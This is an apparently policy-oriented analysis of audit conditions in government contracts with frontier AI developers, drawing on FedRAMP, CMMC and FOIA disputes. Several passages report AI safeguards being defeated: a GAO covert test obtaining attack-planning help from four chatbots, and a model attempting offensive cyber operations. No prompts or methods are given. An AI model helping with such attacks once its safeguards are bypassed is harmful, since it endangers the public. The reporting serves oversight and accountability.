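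The statute's main advantage is that officials don't have to discover the deception themselves. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. Mondaq reports 1,297 new whistleblower suits in fiscal year 2025. An engineer inside the company is far more likely than an agency to know that managers withheld a model from the auditor.

Presidents have also attached this liability to their own policies. In January 2025 President Trump ordered contractors to certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. The Fourth Circuit left the orders in force in February 2026, according to Potomac Law's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction on Anti-DEI Executive Orders*, though it ruled only on whether they were unconstitutional in every application. The precedent only partly applies to audit conditions, because those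 contractors certify compliance with laws that already bind them, while a developer would certify compliance with an audit duty that exists only in its contract.

The dispute over GSA's clause showed that resellers can't safely vouch for a model supplier. An audit condition should therefore leave such statements to the developer, which knows which models exist.

### Why outsiders usually cannot sue

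A patient harmed by a model that should have been audited might have an ordinary injury claim, but could rarely enforce the audit clause. US courts sometimes let a third party enforce a promise made for its benefit, but they are reluctant to do this with government contracts. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let health clinics sue drug manufacturers for charging them more than the manufacturers' price agreements with the government allowed, even though the agreements were meant to lower prices for such clinics. According to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court likewise held in 1964 that an employee could not sue privately under anti-discrimination orders for contractors.

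Competitors have a better chance of enforcing an audit condition, but only when the contract is awarded. If a tender requires an audit and the agency chooses a bidder without one, a losing bidder that paid for its own audit can protest the award. Once the contract begins, a competitor generally can't challenge the agency for failing to enforce it. Whistleblowers can act later, but they need evidence of a false claim. Action against an ordinary breach therefore depends almost entirely on the agency that signed the contract.

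### Officials and auditors

The agency needs someone who can judge whether a developer's objection to an audit is reasonable. A contracting officer may have ten days to decide whether a research model falls within the clause, whether the auditor asked for too much, and whether the agency could manage without the product.

The trend in the Pentagon is discouraging. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the department's January 2026 AI strategy, describes an acquisition workforce "hollowed out" by retirements, buyouts and job cuts. The strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive security approvals, testing and contracting procedures. It also told officials to give weight to a model's "objectivity" but gave them no method for judging it. An audit requirement that came only from department policy could presumably be waived in the same way.

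Congress was also considering cuts to the department's ability to check suppliers. Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that the 2025 defence policy bill would reduce the cost data contractors disclose and the testing that shows whether their products work as promised. Safety audits would need some of the same staff who do these checks, and those staff would have less practice questioning contractors' claims.

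Hiring outside auditors would relieve agencies of the technical work, but few auditors are available. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI had substantially less. Brundage and colleagues judged that the field could probably provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels by recruiting from neighbouring fields, but could not immediately meet demand for the highest.

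A rough calculation supports that judgement. If an auditor costs $250,000 a year including overheads, a $1 million AAL-2 audit pays for four people for a year. Annual audits of ten developers would need 40 people, about as many as METR employed near the top of its range. The existing organisations could manage this if they dropped other work or hired quickly. They would struggle if every major model release required another audit of the same size. The six signatories of the White House Accord are also due to hire auditors from the same small pool by the end of December.

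Auditors' lack of relevant experience is a harder constraint than their number. Most outside assessments have looked at models, and Brundage and colleagues knew of none that explicitly examined a frontier developer's safety and security culture. Conventional security firms can test networks and check access controls, which is established work. Far fewer people have experience judging whether a developer protects its weights adequately or whether managers took a safety team's objections seriously. A large accounting or security firm could lead an audit and subcontract the AI work to specialists, provided it has enough expertise to challenge them.

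The other difficulty is keeping the auditor independent. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may soften its findings to keep the client or its access to the next model, even if the fee does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues compare this danger to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, require disclosure of other financial ties, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers.

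Some ordinary safeguards for auditor independence are hard to apply because there are so few developers. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each, and it would need ten such clients to bring the share down to 10%. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors with other sources of income. Strict rules on shareholdings would also shrink the pool of auditors, because many of the top experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it.

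Alternatives to having the developer pay the auditor include payment by insurers, an industry levy, or a fund that a regulator controls. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend any of them. If the purchasing agency pays, as in the European model clauses, the auditor no longer has to please the developer but may want to please the agency. The agency might prefer a mild report if it depends on the product, or a harsh one if it is in a dispute with the supplier. A central body could reduce both pressures by assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them from a common fund, and rechecking a sample of their work. It would also have to remove firms that repeatedly miss serious problems, which is difficult when only a handful of firms can perform the audit.

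## What the public and parliaments can see

Outsiders can't judge a body that assigns and checks auditors unless they can see some of its work. They need to know whether a deal contains an audit condition, what standard the developer has to meet, and what the auditor found. A government can disclose any of these and withhold the rest. The US government currently withholds most of the information on all three for its closest dealings with frontier developers.

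### The terms of a deal

Anyone can read GSA's standard AI clause, and dozens of companies and civil-society groups commented on the drafts. If GSA added an audit right, the public would know before the first vendor signed. Individually negotiated agreements are much harder to follow. Federal records of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements give the parties, dates and sums. The public knows the terms of OpenAI's later agreement mainly from passages the company chose to post.

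OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", which suggests that a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. Tillipman points out that nobody can check how this works without the full text. Outsiders also can't tell from excerpts whether the agreement includes an audit right. When a model reaches the military inside another company's platform, the limits on its use may be in a private contract between the two companies rather than in the government's agreement.

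A journalist can request the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the act exempts confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for each store's food-stamp revenue. Lower courts had required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that test and held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. An audit report on how a developer protects its model weights would easily meet both conditions.

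British law gives the requester a better chance. Under section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, officials can withhold information that would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. In either country, a buyer that wants to publish part of an audit should say so in the contract, because a developer that has agreed to a public summary can hardly claim later that it expected the summary to stay private.

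The National Health Service's contract with Palantir shows how much a government can withhold even when it publishes a contract. In November 2023 NHS England chose the company to run its Federated Data Platform, which handles millions of patient records. Just before Christmas it published the contract with 417 of the 586 pages completely blank (Digital Health News, *NHSE to republish Palantir patient data contract with fewer redactions*, 2024). The missing material included the section on protecting personal data, references to financial reports and their due dates, and the responsibilities of key staff (Digital Health News, *Good Law Project sues NHSE over heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract*, 2024). An audit clause would contain similar details, such as what the supplier must report, when, and who is responsible.

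Good Law Project, a campaign group that uses litigation, sent NHS England a formal legal letter in February 2024. It argued that the redactions in NHS England's Palantir contract broke the principle of transparency in public procurement, according to UKAuthority's *NHS England to republish Palantir patient data contract with fewer redactions*. On 26 February NHS England promised a fuller version within two weeks. It missed that deadline but by 28 March had published a version that included the section on personal data. No court ruled on the redactions, so the dispute produced no judgment that later challengers could cite.

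According to the campaigners' account in Good Law Project's *A win in the fight for transparency over Palantir’s NHS data contract* (2024), NHS England admitted in the correspondence that the two sides were still agreeing parts of the contract after they had signed it, including a section on personal data. Some of the blanked-out pages may therefore have contained no final terms. A government could likewise announce an audit right while still negotiating its details, and redaction would make that hard to discover. The challengers at least knew how many pages to ask for, because the redacted contract was on a public register.

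### A benchmark that bidders cannot see

The audit standard matters as much as the clause that refers to it, because a developer can pass an easy test and truthfully say that it passed. The main US standard for frontier models is the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, which the NSA director uses to decide whether a model counts as "covered". The voluntary framework built around it is also still unpublished. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson defended withholding the framework, saying that officials need not share information widely merely because it is unclassified.

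Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the framework on 7 August 2026 and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that officials had not disclosed the framework's contents, participants or legal basis. The first release, 132 pages long, came within two weeks. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found almost nothing legible in it beyond the names of two officials.

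On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, answered for all four defendants and withheld everything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that came with the refusal:

| Withheld record | Length | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security; a cybersecurity statute; internal deliberation and legal privilege |
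| Draft executive order of 24 May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could have early access | 46 pages | National security; the same statute; confidential commercial information |

The index is still the most informative official document on the framework. It shows that the framework is seven pages long and that officials were clearing partners for early access from late June, more than a month before the framework was finished. The government used the commercial exemption only for the third group, saying it had drawn the partners from developers' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims, so a judge could still order the release of some pages.

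The public can't be sure which companies take part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor a developer has to disclose a review. People know that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman said so. He called the process "productive".

Tillipman objects that this process could shut companies out of a market through a test they cannot see. Suppose an agency gives bidders extra points if the government has evaluated their model. A small developer asks for an evaluation, is told that its model falls below the threshold, and loses the contract by three points. It can protest against the agency's scoring, which is in the tender documents, but a court could review the tender without examining the benchmark. The developer has no right to see the assessment, because the order lets officials share results "as appropriate",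 and it has no remedy under the order if they made a mistake.

Conversely, as Tillipman reads the order, the NSA director can designate a model that its developer never submitted. The label is a warning about a model's abilities, not an endorsement, so a nervous buyer might choose something else because of it. She gives no example of a developer losing business in either way, and the framework was four months old at the start of December. But the problem would be worse for an audit condition, since a developer can't prepare its records and staff for an auditor who works to an unknown standard.

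Companies that want early access face a smaller version of this problem. Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the order sets no public criteria for trusted partners. A water company that asks for early access and doesn't get it can't tell whether it failed to qualify or was never considered.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. Tillipman describes the instruction as a pause while the government put the executive order into effect, and says testing continued internally.

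Officials finished the framework by early August, but the pause continued. On 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent director. At the start of December, there was no public sign that the instruction had been lifted.

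The halt has been only partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model, is dated 8 July, a month after the instruction. CAISI judged the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and gave its safeguards a mixed review. Later that month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Khanna (2026), a letter to the commerce secretary from a senior House Democrat, quotes their finding that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

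Both of these models are Chinese. Judging from this small sample, Americans can read their government's assessments of foreign models it is unlikely to buy, but not of the American models its agencies use every day. Even the reports on Chinese models seem to have become narrower, because Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published its results on how these models manipulate content.

Republicans also objected. In a June letter, published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the senator asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on it. He was more concerned with American competitiveness and the dangers of Chinese models than with exposing American developers.

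Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could tone down findings to please the industry. Others hope that the arrangement will bring the centre more influence and more money than its current $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If the centre published its reports again, outsiders could compare them with other tests of the same models, which would settle part of this argument.

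Britain's findings reach the public by more routes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable describe several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies left out, so this is weak evidence about which institute tests better. Relying on developers to publish findings also has limits, because they choose what to include.

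AISI's director also told the chair of the House of Commons business committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Members of Parliament thus learned that a test had not taken place, which they could not have learned from a test report. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* adds that the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from the British until American officials had tested them. AISI currently publishes more than its American counterpart, so if this becomes routine, the public will learn less from it before models are released.

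The external auditors due under the White House Accord may not make more information public. The White House statement that CNA quotes gives a date for hiring them but does not mention publishing their findings.

### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep some of this private. Tillipman, who wants far more openness, accepts that a published benchmark would fail almost at once if it revealed its prompts, attack methods, scoring rules or threat scenarios. Developers could train their models to pass it, and hostile states would learn which attacks the government worries about most.

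Publishing findings can also be dangerous. If an auditor discovers that a phrase switches off a model's filter, publishing the phrase before the developer fixes the fault helps attackers. A list of trusted partners might show which hospitals and power companies have early access to strong defensive tools and, by omission, which do not.

Semafor's *View* goes further in defending the secrecy. It suggests that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for attack and defence, and that any government would keep such knowledge to itself. It also argues that there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. If so, a published pass could mislead buyers into thinking that a model had been certified as safe. But Semafor concedes that keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence, and notes that regulators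 do not approve drugs or test cars this way.

These arguments justify withholding test questions, unrepaired faults and perhaps partners' names, but they don't obviously justify withholding the rest. A government could reveal who conducts a review, what risks it covers, how long it takes and how a developer can appeal, and this wouldn't help anyone cheat on the tests or break into a network. If the seven-page framework mixes such procedures with classified thresholds, officials could remove the thresholds and publish the procedures. However, they told Protect Democracy that no part could reasonably be separated for release.

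### Designs that keep the tests private

Tillipman proposes instead that CAISI publish a common method and a standard that developers, competitors, Congress and courts could all read. Accredited outside assessors would do the testing in secure conditions, and the NSA would supply the classified threats in a confidential annex. A developer would then know, for example, that its model had to resist attempts to make it write working attack code, but not which software the testers would target. If the model failed, the developer could at least argue that the assessor had misapplied the published method.

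The government has not tried this for frontier models, but in August NIST began a similar public programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). It covers image analysis at first, with quantum science as one of its subjects. These subjects are much less sensitive than cyberattacks, so the programme can show that hidden questions are compatible with public rules, but not whether the NSA would accept the arrangement.

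Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory government reviews, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. Liu's proposal to use federally funded research centres largely avoids this objection, because centres such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already do similar work for the agencies concerned. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

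Her assessors would make errors less likely, but they would show the public little more than it sees now. They might also be reluctant to contradict the NSA, because it is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors several of these centres. Her other proposal, public criteria for trusted partners, would do more for transparency. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a grid operator could see whether it qualified without a published list of names. She made both proposals in October 2026, and neither has been tried.

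By contrast, there is a recent example of a summary report. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT at a senator's request. Investigators posed as ordinary users planning a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. They got past the safeguards of all four and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO withheld the prompts and methods from its public report of 18 November and did not identify which platform did what. The report also covers the companies' replies; for example, GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms.

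GAO thus published an alarming finding without giving readers instructions. But because the report doesn't name the developers, an agency can't use it to choose between suppliers. An audit summary for buyers would have to name the developer. It would also be harder to agree on, because the auditor would be summarising a company's internal records, whereas GAO tested products that anyone can use. The earlier draft audit clause deals with that by settling in advance what the auditor may publish.

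A buyer could let legislators and auditors see more than the public does by reserving the right to give the full audit report, in confidence, to the national audit office and named committees. GAO's test is not a precedent for this, because it needed no access to anything private, and the British institute's letter to a committee chair covered which models it had tested, not everything it found. Congress may soon get access through adversarial investigations instead. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records promises from incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies.

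A subpoena can compel disclosure of a document that a contract keeps private, but it usually comes after something has gone wrong, and the recipient may resist for months. A standing right of access would be quicker, but it would not replace a public summary, because a legislator who reads a confidential report may be unable to tell voters, or the next agency that wants to buy the model, what it contained.

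## What cloud and cybersecurity contracting shows

US agencies have twice made security checks a condition of doing business, first for cloud services and then for defence contractors' computer systems. Both programmes began as executive policy, and Tillipman cites them as evidence that a federal framework can become a requirement and outlast the administration that introduced it. Both have lasted, but their record of finding security problems and acting on them is much weaker.

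### How a cloud service gets approved

Before 2011, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, often repeating work another agency had just finished. The federal chief information officer, VanRoekel (2011), set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in a memorandum of 8 December, *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*. He told agencies to use one set of security requirements, write them into their contracts and share the results. FedRAMP opened in June 2012, and services already in use had two years to comply.

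VanRoekel could act without a new statute because a 2002 law already made agencies responsible for securing their information, including on contractors' systems. No such law covers the safety practices of AI developers, so an audit condition would have a weaker legal basis.

Under the original process, the provider hires an assessment firm with government-approved accreditation. The firm tests the service against a list of controls from NIST, and the list is longer for services that hold more sensitive data. Its report goes to the government with the provider's security plan and a schedule for fixing any faults. An official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, issues an "authority to operate". The assessors return periodically after that.

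For years, providers had two routes to approval. A board of chief information officers from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA selected some services and reviewed them itself. Any other provider had to find an agency willing to sponsor it, which was difficult because the sponsor did much of the work and every later customer benefited from it.

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) gives the best figures on cost, though they come from a small sample. Eight providers estimated that they had spent between $300,000 and $3.7 million on approval, with an average of about $1.55 million. One provider's $367,000 covered only the assessment firm, while a small business's $3 million also included its own staff, contractors and infrastructure changes. Sponsoring agencies mostly spent between $69,000 and $400,000 per service. The $1 million that Brundage and colleagues estimate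 for an AAL-2 audit may therefore understate a developer's total spending, since preparing for an audit can cost more than hiring the auditor.

Approval was also slow, taking more than a year on average in 2024, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025).

Still, the programme grew. An earlier GAO audit found that the 24 largest agencies held 390 authorisations in June 2017 and 926 two years later. By April 2023 they held 1,478, and FedRAMP had approved 300 services. That is roughly five agency authorisations for each service, so agencies did reuse one another's work. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants a single audit of a frontier developer to serve many public buyers.

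Agencies themselves followed the rule less consistently. In 2019, 15 of the 24 reported using cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised. One used 90 such services, and the other 14 used 157 in total. Nine agencies still reported using unauthorised services in early fiscal year 2023, more than a decade after the memorandum. Some services met special needs or were older than the programme, but GAO also blamed the White House budget office for not monitoring compliance adequately. An audit condition could fail in the same way if nobody checks whether contracting officers apply it.

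Congress put FedRAMP into statute in December 2022, eleven years after it began. This made the programme more permanent, but the process kept changing. In July 2024 the White House budget office replaced VanRoekel's memorandum with *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024). Two months later the House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that the administration had closed one route to approval before it had a replacement, leaving in limbo providers that had already invested in the process.

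### The Microsoft case

FedRAMP's hardest test involved Microsoft, a supplier the government already depended on. The case concerned Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reconstructed the case from internal records and interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors.

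The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020, after an outside assessor had examined it, and began using it across the department. FedRAMP's own reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Microsoft said the request was too challenging. The reviewers narrowed it to the email service but still did not get what they wanted. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

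By then it was too late to refuse, because agencies could use GCC High while FedRAMP reviewed it, and it had spread through the government and the defence industry. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with Microsoft and criticised the reviewers. A second team started work in 2024, reviewed only two of the product's many services, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised it anyway on 26 December 2024, largely because a refusal would have disrupted the agencies already using it, and warned buyers of unknown risks in an attached report.

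Microsoft disputes much of this and says it provided comprehensive documentation. Its representative argued that FedRAMP had never set a standard for the diagrams. He had a point, but the reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same kind of detail. The Justice Department official went to work for Microsoft in 2025, and the company says her hiring was unrelated to the authorisation.

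According to a former reviewer, two outside assessors that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that they could not get enough information to assess the product properly. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams.

FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because it knew that assessors might not want to criticise the clients who paid them. The warnings gave officials useful information, but an agency that relied on the formal report would have missed them. GSA says that being paid by the client creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that auditors should report any problems in their findings.

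For an AI audit, this supports having the government choose and pay the auditor. It also shows why an agency should wait until the audit is finished before using a model widely. A department can withdraw a new model without much trouble if only 200 staff used it during the audit, but if 200,000 did, the official who reads a bad report will be under pressure to accept the model anyway.

### The redesign since 2025

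GSA launched a faster version of the programme, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Under the old process, providers assembled hundreds or thousands of pages about individual controls. According to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), providers now show how their existing practices meet a set of "key security indicators", and they can apply without a sponsor. Many of the checks run automatically, so an agency can see a provider's security status in near real time and need not rely on a yearly assessment.

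Approvals rose quickly. GSA (2025) counted 114 authorisations in fiscal year 2025 by July, compared with 49 in all of the previous year, and estimated that each took about five weeks. Only four of the 114 came through the new pilot, so most of the increase happened under the old standard. MeriTalk reported 502 authorised services in 2026, shortly before FedRAMP issued new rules for the whole programme in June.

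AI companies have benefited directly, because FedRAMP gave AI services priority in its second pilot, which produced its first authorisations in March 2026 (FedRAMP 2026). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will 2026) reports that in November Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first company to complete the full new process at the level closest to the old "moderate" one. The approval is some evidence of how safely a service handles government data, but not of what the underlying model can do or how its developer decides on releases.

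Whether faster approval means weaker checks is still disputed. FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget when ProPublica investigated, and former staff called it little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says oversight has become stronger. But it also told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", and that agencies make that decision with the information FedRAMP gives them. The budget office's 2024 memorandum had described FedRAMP as an expert body able to test providers' claims. The programme's purpose has therefore changed considerably, even though it is backed by statute.

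The June 2026 rules also leave more to the provider. According to Mondaq's *Time For A Change*, companies are largely expected to define and justify their own security methods. The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and approvals under the old standard will end by December 2028. Automated checks may well catch a missed software update sooner than a yearly visit would, but they are less likely to expose a badly designed system, such as the one FedRAMP's reviewers suspected at Microsoft.

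### Defence contractors and their own word

The Pentagon's programme took the opposite course, starting with trust and adding outside checks later. It goes back to an executive order of November 2010 on "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified material such as technical drawings. A clause in defence contracts later required companies holding such material to protect it to a NIST standard with 110 requirements. This requirement began in 2016, and compliance became mandatory by the end of 2017. The Pentagon accepted companies' own assessments of whether they complied.

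*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), written by a US Air Force major at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws lessons for AI from what happened next. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited nine contractors and found that they were not meeting many of the requirements, including some of the most basic. Nine companies are too few to estimate an industry-wide failure rate, but the result was bad enough to show that self-assessment could not be relied on.

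The inspector general also criticised department officials for not verifying the security of contractors' networks, and some of them for sending documents without the markings that tell a contractor how to handle them. The Pentagon did not set training requirements for its own staff until 2020, about three years after the contractors' deadline. A 2023 review found that many employees were still not completing the training consistently.

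After the 2019 audit, the Pentagon introduced three levels of assessment. At the lowest level, a company still assessed itself. At the middle level, officials read its security plan and interviewed its staff, and at the highest they inspected the site. The Pentagon also proposed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which most suppliers would need an inspection by an accredited private firm before winning a contract.

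Industry objected to the cost and to the role of the private assessors. Frank Kendall also objected, shortly before he became secretary of the Air Force, arguing that a private firm would in effect decide who could bid, which was the government's job. After about 850 public comments, the Pentagon cut the number of suppliers that needed outside certification by 65%, from 221,286 to 78,085.

The objection about cost was reasonable. Schoemaker reports official estimates of about $14,300 a year for a company that assesses itself and $37,000 for one that needs certification. Neither estimate includes the cost of meeting the requirements. Across 80,000 companies, the difference comes to $1.8 billion a year.

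Meanwhile, compliance stayed poor. A 2022 Pentagon report on audits of 117 suppliers identified hundreds of unmet requirements. In a survey of 300 defence suppliers the same year, 70% claimed, based on a self-assessment, that they complied, but only 13% met the minimum. The survey is weaker evidence than the audits, but its results are consistent with theirs.

CMMC finally entered contracts on 10 November 2025, with a phased schedule:

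| Start of phase | Main requirement for new contracts |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Self-assessment at the two lower levels, with a senior official at the company affirming the result |
| November 2026 | Certification by an outside assessor for many contracts that involve controlled information |
| November 2027 | Assessment by government staff for the most sensitive programmes |
| November 2028 | The full programme in all contracts it covers |

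On that schedule, outside certification became a general requirement about nine years after the security duty did. At the start of December 2026 it had been in force for less than a month, which is too short a time to tell whether it has improved compliance.

The two programmes reached independent checks and a firm legal basis at very different speeds.

| Step | Cloud services | Defence contractors' systems |
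|---|---|---|
| Executive policy | December 2011 | November 2010 |
| Security duty on suppliers | From June 2012; existing services by 2014 | From 2016; mandatory by the end of 2017 |
| Independent checks | From the start, by firms the provider pays | Samples from 2019; certification phased in from November 2026 |
| Firm legal basis | Statute in December 2022 | Procurement regulation in November 2025 |

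### How cybersecurity failures came to light

For years, the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own statements about their cybersecurity, and some of the contractors' employees knew when those statements were false. The Justice Department announced in 2021 that it would use the False Claims Act against companies that misrepresent their cybersecurity. Five settlements show how such cases tend to start.

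| Organisation | Settlement | Alleged failure | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresenting its compliance with cybersecurity terms in federal contracts | A former employee |
| Penn State University, 2024 | $1.25 million | Missing controls on defence and NASA contracts | The former chief information officer of its research laboratory |
| MORSECORP, 2025 | $4.6 million | A false security score and other breaches | A whistleblower |
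| Raytheon and Nightwing, 2025 | $8.4 million | Missing controls on an internal system used for defence work | A former director of engineering |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, 2025 | $875,000 | Missing controls and a false security score | Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team |

Each of the five cases began with a whistleblower's lawsuit. The cases suggest that the government would have learned little from the companies' own statements. They don't prove that audits are useless, because an auditor who finds a fault usually gets it corrected without a lawsuit, and whistleblowers have a financial reason to sue.

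The MORSECORP case is the most instructive for drafting an audit clause. The company had told the Pentagon that it scored 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. The consultant had found the error but reported it only to the company. Under the White House Accord, an external auditor would likewise report to a committee of the developer's board. A contract should require the auditor to send its findings to the government at the same time.

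Outside checks also add another party that a contractor's staff could deceive. In December 2025 prosecutors charged a former Accenture employee with misleading agencies about the security of a cloud platform and hiding its faults from the assessors, according to ProPublica. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not accused Accenture of wrongdoing, and the company says it reported the matter to the government itself.

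The sums are modest for a large company. The biggest of the five settlements, $9 million, would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. A frontier developer would have more reason to fear that a lawsuit could make its internal documents public.

### Applying the record to frontier AI

AI audits differ from CMMC most favourably in the number of companies they would cover. CMMC's cost became a political problem because tens of thousands of suppliers, many of them small, had to pay it. There are perhaps ten frontier developers, so annual AAL-2 audits of all of them would cost about $10 million at the estimate used earlier, roughly what FedRAMP spends in a year. Having so few developers is also a drawback, because each is harder to replace than a maker of machine parts. The Microsoft case is the closer comparison on this point.

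Schoemaker thinks third-party auditing could work well for AI because assessors would examine one product, as they do for cloud services, rather than a company's practices as a whole. His argument fits a hospital's triage software better than it fits a frontier developer. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose examine the company as well as its products, so they are broader than a FedRAMP assessment and, in some ways, than CMMC, which covers only the systems that hold government information.

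A more serious difference is that AI audits lack an agreed standard. A cloud assessor can check whether a provider encrypts its stored data with an approved method, and two competent assessors should usually agree. Even so, some providers told GAO that assessors interpreted the same requirements differently, and FedRAMP and Microsoft argued for years about how detailed a diagram had to be. An AI auditor has to answer questions such as whether a model's safeguards are strong enough for release. No written threshold exists for that judgment, and what counts as strong enough may change with the next model.

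An agency could divide the audit into two parts. The first would cover how the developer protects its model weights. This depends largely on access controls, monitoring and staff vetting, so an auditor could apply existing security standards now and give a pass or fail. The audit would have to go beyond FedRAMP certification, which covers the service that agencies use but may leave out the computers on which the company trains its next model. The second part would cover dangerous capabilities and release decisions, and the auditor could report its findings without a grade. A security failure would be a breach of contract, while a worrying finding about the model would give the agency the right to pause its use. The agency could add standards for the second part at renewal, once they mature.

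Schoemaker also recommends matching the depth of checking to the risk, and criticizes the White House's 2024 guidance for setting the same minimum practices for an AI-guided sorting arm in a factory and the seeker on a missile. Matching checks to risk is sensible for products built for one purpose. A frontier model, however, may draft letters in one office and help choose targets in another, and the developer's release process is the same for both. Risk could still determine which purchases require an audit, but once one does, there's little point in auditing the company less thoroughly for the others.

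He advises using private auditors for the technical work and leaving the final decision to the government. FedRAMP was set up that way, and the dispute over CMMC was partly about whether the Pentagon had given up that decision. He would also create a central office of AI specialists to oversee the assessments, because the Pentagon found that ordinary contracting offices could not judge technical controls. The Microsoft case suggests that such an office needs enough staff to finish a difficult review and enough political support to refuse a product that another department wants.

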